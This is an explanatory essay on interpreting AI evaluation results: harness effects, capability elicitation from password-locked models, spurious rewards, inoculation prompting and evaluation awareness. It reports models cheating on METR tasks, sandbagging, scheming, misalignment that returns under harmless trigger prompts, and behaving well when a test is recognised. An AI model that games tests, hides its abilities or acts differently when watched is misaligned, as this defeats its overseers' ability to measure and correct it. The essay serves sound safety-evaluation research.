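The first estimate is closest to a lower bound. Counting every run in which the model cheated as a failure probably makes the estimate too low, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of them. But any cheating that METR missed would push the estimate up. With the statistical uncertainty included, the data support a claim of roughly "at least five hours".

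Discarding the runs probably biases the result. It left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. A model may also cheat most on tasks it can't solve honestly, in which case the remaining runs would be on easier tasks. The filler experiments had the same problem when researchers discarded the replies in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reasoned.

The largest figure includes evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws in a test environment, which an evaluator of cyber risk would want to know. It does not show that the model can do 270 hours of legitimate software work.

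METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and it based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This upper-bound judgment therefore rests largely on evidence from outside the test. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

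Rankings based on these figures are unreliable too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to establish that order. METR believes that the prompts in the agent program and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt could therefore raise or lower the measured time horizon without changing how well the model writes software. An evaluator who saw a gain from a new prompt would need to compare cheating rates before comparing scores.

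### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and the form of its input. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a harness can matter. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

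ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
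|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is a lower bound on what Astra can do on these games with ordinary memory features. It is the best of six settings, but the selection hardly matters because all six are above 96%. The 62.7% lets us compare Astra with other models when they all have the same simple interface.

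TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison of scores from different harnesses. Many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

The gain from the Provider Adapter harness has a plausible explanation, unlike the gain from the "deep breath" phrase. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI turned on both retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI had read the model's attempts and noticed that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once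 the history passed 175,000 characters.

This explanation fits both the transcripts and the sixfold reduction in the tokens the model wrote. But OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed or whether they interact. An evaluator could also run a sham control here, retaining an equal amount of reasoning from a different game, to test whether the content of the memory matters.

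The lower bound would hold even if nobody had explained the gain. With the explanation, we can also predict that the Standard harness will understate the ability of any model that depends on remembering its earlier reasoning. Results for Claude Opus 5 provide some support for this. It scored 30.16% with the Standard harness, while Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a score of 99.95% with its own harness. That is a vendor's claim, and its harness may help for other reasons. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

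An evaluator who had taken 30.16% as the limit of Opus 5's ability would have been badly wrong. The ranking is also less informative than it looks, because Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points with the Standard harness, yet both come close to 100% with a harness that suits them. A shared harness gives every model the same interface, but that interface may suit one company's models better than another's. OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize defends the simple interface, arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes both scores, which seems the best solution, since a buyer and someone studying progress over time need different figures.

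A harness can also solve part of the task. ARC Prize tested Astra with a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. Because Astra wrote these tools, they count toward what it can do with a computer. If a developer had built a maze solver into the harness, the score would be a lower bound only on what the model and the solver can do together.

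### Models with planted abilities

C is normally unknown, so researchers can't tell how close an elicitation method came to it. They can avoid this problem by planting a hidden ability in a model and checking which methods reveal it. Chemists test their instruments similarly, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much the instrument detects.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) did this by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The evaluator then had to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning (further training) on a few good worked examples was often enough, even when the examples came from a narrow part of the subject. When the evaluator had no examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, often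 worked too, though less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) made the hidden abilities harder to find by using circuit-breaking in addition to ordinary password-locked models. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is absent, whereas ordinary locking trains only the output (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

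Hofstätter and colleagues tried several elicitation methods on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons and on programming tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden knowledge from both kinds of model, but steering the models' internal activity failed. Useful prompting methods included giving solved examples and writing the start of the model's answer, and combining methods helped. On the programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability.

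An evaluator who had used only prompts on the programming tasks would have wrongly reported that the circuit-broken models could not program well. The experiment ranks the methods without explaining why any of them works, so Hofstätter and colleagues' recommendation to fine-tune wherever possible rests entirely on results. Fine-tuning needs its own control, however, because it can teach a new ability as well as uncover an old one. An evaluator could give the same training to a similar model that never had the ability, and count only the difference between the two models' scores as elicited ability.

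A method that finds planted abilities may still miss natural ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that hide their abilities during tests, cautions that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. Finding planted abilities is therefore a minimum requirement for a method. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses an ability known to be present can't support a claim that another ability is absent.

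### When random rewards raise scores

Sometimes a gain appears after a procedure that should have taught the model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer normally receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the correctness rule with several worse ones, including a coin toss. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

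| What earned the reward | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| An answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they are an unusually clean sham control for training. Compared with that control, rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points. The result did not transfer to Llama and OLMo models, which mostly gained little or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues warned them to try other families.

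The researchers' own explanation starts with the Qwen model's use of Python. Before the training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Prompting could produce some of the same gain. When the researchers made each answer begin "Let's solve this using Python," Qwen's score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. Code explains only part of the gain from training, because wrong-answer rewards still raised the MATH-500 score when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer that mentioned Python.

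It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, and Shao and colleagues calculate that this limit (clipping) favors whatever the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards brought no improvement on average, though some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, where GRPO drifted toward whichever of two equally good options the model already preferred and a more basic algorithm did not. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a rival view that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers receive a reward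 by chance.

Wu and colleagues blame memorization. They generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and only correct rewards steadily improved performance on them. This is good evidence against a general benefit from random rewards, although long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds signs of memorization in Qwen models and none in Llama or OLMo. One of its two main examples, the Minerva-Math benchmark, fits this explanation less well. Scores on Minerva-Math were among those that shifted most, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of its problems word for word in Wu and colleagues' test. The model might still have seen the same problems in other words.

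*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated problems, so memorization can't explain everything. The experiments used versions of a single OLMo model saved at different stages of its training. In one experiment, a late version that started at 13.5% was trained on a fixed set of answers with random rewards. The best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. An earlier version, trained on the same answers with the same rewards, never got above 9.5%. The quality of the rewarded answers can't account for this difference, so it must come from the model being trained.

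Selecting the best of 16 runs can't have supplied the ability, because the choice conveys at most four bits of information about the answers (log₂ 16), far too little to raise a score from 13.5% to 80%. The best run is therefore reasonable evidence that the late version has an ability that is easy to elicit. It would be a poor predictor of another run's score, and the large variation between runs might also explain why other researchers saw no gain with OLMo.

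Mao and colleagues also found two versions that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%, a difference that their starting scores did not predict.

Part of the original gain may have come from a poorly measured baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most had understated how well the models did before training. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated. The causes of the low baseline scores included unsuitable prompts, poor settings and answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Wu and colleagues likewise found that wrapping questions in Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's score.

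An appendix by Shao and colleagues supports this criticism. They tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any training.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Long instructions on format (Sober) | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Short step-by-step instruction (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Latin placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum…") | 68.8% | 84.1% |

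Training with random rewards raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% with the default prompt to 70.8%. Prompting with a paragraph of meaningless Latin raised it to 68.8% without any training, and chance could explain the two-point difference. Easier scoring accounts for at most a small part of the Latin's effect, because the share of readable answers rose by only 5.2 points while accuracy rose by 19.4. Shao and colleagues note that other irrelevant texts did not always help. To measure what the training added, an evaluator would have to run both the original and the trained model with each prompt.

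The cause of the training gain hardly matters for a lower bound on capability, since the untrained model could already score about 69%. Whether the model solved those problems or remembered them matters much more. AIME 2025 is a better test of this because the mathematics competition was held after the models' training data ends. On its 30 questions, rewards for anything other than a correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

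## How should an unexplained improvement in measured safety be treated?

One method that works is enough to show that a model can do something. A safety claim is harder to support, because it says that something won't happen, even in conditions nobody has tested. Let r(c) be the rate at which a model misbehaves in condition c, such as a particular kind of prompt, and let R be the highest rate in any condition in which people will use the model. Then, for every such condition that an evaluator tests,

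r(c) ≤ R

The lower-bound argument for capabilities also applies here, but a lower bound on R doesn't help an evaluator show that a model is safe. If the model misbehaves in 10% of test conversations, R is at least 10%. If it never misbehaves, the test shows only that R is at least zero, which was already certain.

Average rates can hide the same problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of conversations about boats and in no others, and one conversation in 1,000 is about boats. A test of 500 ordinary conversations would find no misbehavior about 90% of the time. But a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 2,000 failures daily.

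Mistakes about safety also do more harm than mistakes about capability. An unexplained rise in measured capability usually makes a company more careful, so if the rise is false, the company wastes money on safeguards. After an unexplained improvement in measured safety, it may release the model more widely or drop another safeguard, and it may discover the mistake only after the model has done harm.

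### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting improves safety scores, but researchers disagree about why. Developers can use it when their training data would teach a model both a useful trait and an unwanted one. They fine-tune the model on this data with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method on a toy task. They rewrote the answers to GSM8K problems in Spanish and capital letters, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and then asked it ordinary chat questions without the added instruction.

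| Instruction during training | Spanish afterwards | Capitals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

The separation was imperfect, since the instruction about Spanish also weakened the capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

The method matters for safety because it can reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues took three datasets that cause this and added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that read "You are a malicious, evil assistant." With all three, the trained model gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without the prompt, and it still learned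 the narrow behavior.

They also tried a sham prompt on the insecure code. One of their working prompts described a model that writes code, often with subtle errors. The sham kept most of this wording but replaced the mention of errors with a remark that users often ask for code. It did not reduce misalignment.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on four other problems: code that hard-codes the answer to a visible test, a review grader that relies on a misleading cue, a mathematics assistant that agrees with wrong answers, and toxic replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all four, mostly without impairing the skill the models were supposed to learn. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse. Wording also mattered. For the mathematics assistant,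 "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Both groups explain the results by saying that the prompt removes the pressure to learn the trait. When a model gives a training text probability p, the penalty is −ln(p), and training changes the model's parameters to reduce it. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after "You always speak in Spanish." The penalty is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this explaining away and measures it by the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 6.8 in this example.

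If this is right, prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training should also inoculate against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of five tests. Tan and colleagues tested the idea by changing what a prompt brings out. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. A matching sentence for capitals, "You are Alice.", had a weaker effect.

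The fifth test by Wichers and colleagues fits this explanation poorly. It used Qwen 2's base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the prompts made the model hard-code answers before fine-tuning, yet some still inoculated it. Perhaps those prompts raised the probability of hard-coding by too little to show up in a sample of answers.

### Inoculating with irrelevant sentences

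The same scores could come from conditionalization, in which the model learns the trait but shows it only when some feature of the training prompt is present. Testing the model without that prompt can't separate the two explanations, because both predict a low score.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tried to separate them on seven tasks from the two 2025 papers. In some runs they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In others they used many rewordings of the inoculation prompt, thousands on most tasks, so that the model could not easily associate a trait with one fixed sentence. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence for each effect to be.

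| Task | Irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait | The fixed inoculation prompt also suppressed the wanted trait | Rewording restored some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
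| Exploiting a stated scoring rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Hard-coded test answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Rewording also often brought back the unwanted trait. On insecure code, it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. If only the instruction's meaning mattered, the rewordings should have worked about as well as the original. But Riché and Warncke caution that varied wording may also interfere with genuine inoculation by making the model slower to link the trait to the instruction.

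They conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of the published effect in at least some cases, but they can't say how much. They still think inoculation, when it works well, mostly acts on the unwanted trait. Their evidence is limited because they used small models and only one training run per data point.

In a summary on Anthropic's website, Wichers and colleagues report that irrelevant changes to the training prompt have a "much smaller effect" than asking for the unwanted behavior. This conflicts less with Riché and Warncke's results than it seems to, because a much smaller effect can still matter and most of the suppression they found with irrelevant prompts was moderate.

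The two groups also measured different things. Wichers and colleagues mainly measured behavior shown directly in the training examples, such as hard-coded answers. In three of Riché and Warncke's tasks, the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, a side effect of the training. A weak association with the prompt may be enough to stop a side effect from spreading but not to suppress what every example demonstrates. Tan and colleagues' sham prompt counts against this explanation because it did not work against emergent misalignment. But it was only one prompt, and Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant prompts differ widely in their effects.

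Some inoculation prompts may also seem more effective than they are. An instruction to pass the visible test and fail on other inputs describes exactly what the hard-coding examples contain, so the model has little left to learn from them. Riché and Warncke regard this as suppressing training in general, and it would widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Suppressed training can't fully explain the results, because some of the inoculated coding models wrote more correct solutions than they had before training.

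An evaluator could help settle how large each effect is by running one set of irrelevant and inoculation prompts on the same models, with several training runs each. The evaluator would also have to test every model with its training prompt restored, because conditionalization predicts that the trait will then return.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back emergent misalignment in a model inoculated with the malicious prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such triggers. After similar training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under system prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so the prompts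 alone did not cause the misalignment.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, all to questions with an unusual formatting instruction. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions with that instruction. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so when tested without the prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates.

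With one trigger, some training runs never produced the persona and others produced it in 90% of replies. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one brought it back.

Other treatments left hidden triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have concluded that diluting the insecure code had worked.

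Most of these experiments trained a model on text it had not written, but in the reinforcement learning that companies use, a model usually learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

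Reasoning in the training data also seemed to help, but a control suggests that the reasoning text explains only a small part of the benefit. After ordinary training, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to 18.4% of questions under the inoculation prompt. When the training answers came from a model that reasoned first, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it deleted. Training on the reasoning text therefore accounted for only 3.2 points of the 15.3-point improvement.

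According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has started using the method to train Claude. Dubiński's team suggests that a model that learns from its own answers, with reasoning, may end up with fewer triggers. They did not test this under full reinforcement learning, so their experiments are not strong evidence against Anthropic's result.

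### A look inside inoculated models

In August 2026, an independent researcher posted an experiment on a web forum. It used behavior and internal measurements to separate the two explanations. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with different system prompts, then removed the prompts and asked the model 41 questions unrelated to medicine.

| System prompt during training | Misaligned answers |
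|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| One of three irrelevant facts | 14.3% |
| 2,500 rewordings of the malicious prompt | 16.7% |
| (No fine-tuning) | 3.7% |

If the irrelevant facts count as the sham, 23.1 points of the 33.8-point improvement are nonspecific and 10.7 points are specific to the malicious prompt. The 10.7-point figure may be an underestimate, because the malicious prompt had already brought the rate down to that of the original model.

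The researcher then measured a direction in the model's internal activity associated with misalignment. Removing this direction from the misaligned model cut its misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. Without their training prompts, the three inoculated models showed little activity along this direction. With the prompts restored, their activity moved about halfway back toward the misaligned model's level. The bad medical advice returned too. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched that advice, the model trained with the malicious prompt scored 0.05 without the prompt and 0.79 with it.

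On a shorter set of eight questions, restoring the malicious prompt produced 36.8% misaligned answers. The original model gave 39.7% under the same prompt, so the prompt alone could account for this result, without any hidden misalignment returning. Restoring an irrelevant fact, however, produced 22.6%, compared with 0.2% in the original model. New facts, including "A standard piano has eighty-eight keys," also produced misaligned answers.

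Without any prompt, both inoculated models looked safe on these eight questions, with rates of 0.0% and 0.4%. But the irrelevant facts left a more worrying trigger, because commercial system prompts often contain factual statements.

This evidence is preliminary, comes from one model and one dataset, and does not appear to have been peer-reviewed. The researcher registered some of the analysis in advance, but added the internal measurements with restored prompts and the test of new facts after seeing data. Much of the direction used for the internal measurement probably reflects medical training rather than misalignment, because a model trained on good medical advice lay 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one. Dubiński and colleagues also found harmless triggers after inoculation with the malicious prompt, so that prompt may not always be the safer choice.

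Internal measurements can still help an evaluator decide what to test. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity under many system prompts with its average activity on the inoculated training examples. The closer the match, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter model. For similarity between the prompts' texts, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51, and for capital letters, text similarity did not predict the triggers at all.

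Kwon and colleagues correlated the internal similarity with the total rate of misbehavior, not with the increase over the original model, so part of this correlation may come from prompts that would make any model misbehave. They also chose the layer with the highest correlation, an advantage the text comparison lacked. They do not claim that the internal similarity causes the misbehavior. An evaluator could still use the similarity to rank thousands of candidate prompts and run full tests on only the most suspicious.

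### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness can also make a measured safety improvement disappear in deployment. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, then behave differently with real users.

This possibility complicates the results of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the model's developers did not intend. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

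After the training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, while unawareness made them more common. They concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

By a rough calculation, awareness of being tested could account for the whole improvement only if o3 recognized nearly every test after training. Recognizing a test makes covert actions rarer, so before training, o3's rate in tests it did not recognize must have been at least its overall rate of 13%. If training only made o3 better at recognizing tests, the rate in unrecognized tests would not have fallen. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean that o3 failed to recognize at most about 3% of tests (0.4 ÷ 13). Its written reasoning can't rule out such widespread recognition, because o3 may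 recognize a test without mentioning it.

Awareness could matter even if it explains only part of the drop. If unrecognized tests resemble real use, then

rate in use ≤ measured rate ÷ share of tests the model does not recognize

With a measured rate of 0.4%, the rate in use could be as high as 0.8% if the model recognized half the tests, or 4% if it recognized 90% of them. An evaluator who can't estimate the share of tests the model recognized can't give a useful upper limit on the rate in use.

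Evaluators with access to a model's internals can try to directly reduce its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that suppressed internal representations of being evaluated, after which some kinds of misbehavior became more common. As with Minerva-7B, changing another concept that is equally active in the prompt would be a stricter control than making a random change. If misbehavior does not increase, the evaluator has to show that the intervention reduced awareness.

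### Which explanations must an evaluator rule out?

Developers who insisted on a complete explanation of how a treatment works would have to do without useful treatments. Dubiński and colleagues think inoculation and the other treatments they studied may still be worth using if developers know their limits. The treatments often eliminated misalignment on standard questions and also reduced it when triggers were present.

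Having an explanation does not guarantee safety either. The account based on reduced training pressure was plausible and had experimental support, but it did not predict that the prompt "You write secure code" would bring misalignment back. Tan and colleagues found this by trying the prompt, and called the result surprising. Internal measurements can also mislead. In the forum experiment, measurements without a system prompt made the misalignment look mostly gone, and only repeating them with the training prompts restored showed that it was not.

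A more practical standard is to rule out the particular explanations under which the improvement would vanish in use.

| Possible explanation | What could happen in use | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | A prompt that resembles the training brings the behavior back | Try the training prompt, rewordings, opposites and irrelevant sentences, and run the original model on each |
| Evaluation awareness | The model misbehaves when it sees no sign of a test | Make tests more realistic, and change the model's awareness directly |
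| Too narrow a test | The model behaves well in conversation but not when it uses tools | Test the tasks that people will give it |
| Little learning of any kind | The behavior returns when the developer restores the missing skill | Check that the model learned what it was supposed to learn |

The third row has a precedent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that ordinary safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

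This standard does not require an evaluator to know whether inoculation reduces the pressure to learn a trait or quickly ties the trait to an instruction. The difference matters little as long as the trait stays absent in the conditions of use. If a harmless prompt brings the trait back, the evaluator has found a danger under either explanation.

Outside evaluators would need the inoculation prompts and a description of the training data to test convincingly for conditionalization. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't seen the harmful data is unlikely to guess its cues, and that searching every possible trigger may be impractical. Developers can record which phrases their system prompts contain and test those first.

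If such a test finds triggers, developers can change the method without waiting for a full explanation. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of parameters that already produces the unwanted trait, which they attached during training and removed before use. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker surprising triggers than prompts did. It also suppressed traits that no prompt could bring out beforehand. However, the versions that kept more of the wanted trait generally had more triggers, and the margins of error on overall performance were wide.

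*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes another approach, using the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get varied prompts, including irrelevant statements and instructions against the trait, so that training also pairs good behavior with prompts that might otherwise come to trigger the trait.

New versions need the same checks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that puts an invented word in its inoculation prompts. Before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, telling it that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode did not change its rate of misaligned answers. After the fine-tuning, these cues did change the rate, although none of them contained the invented word.
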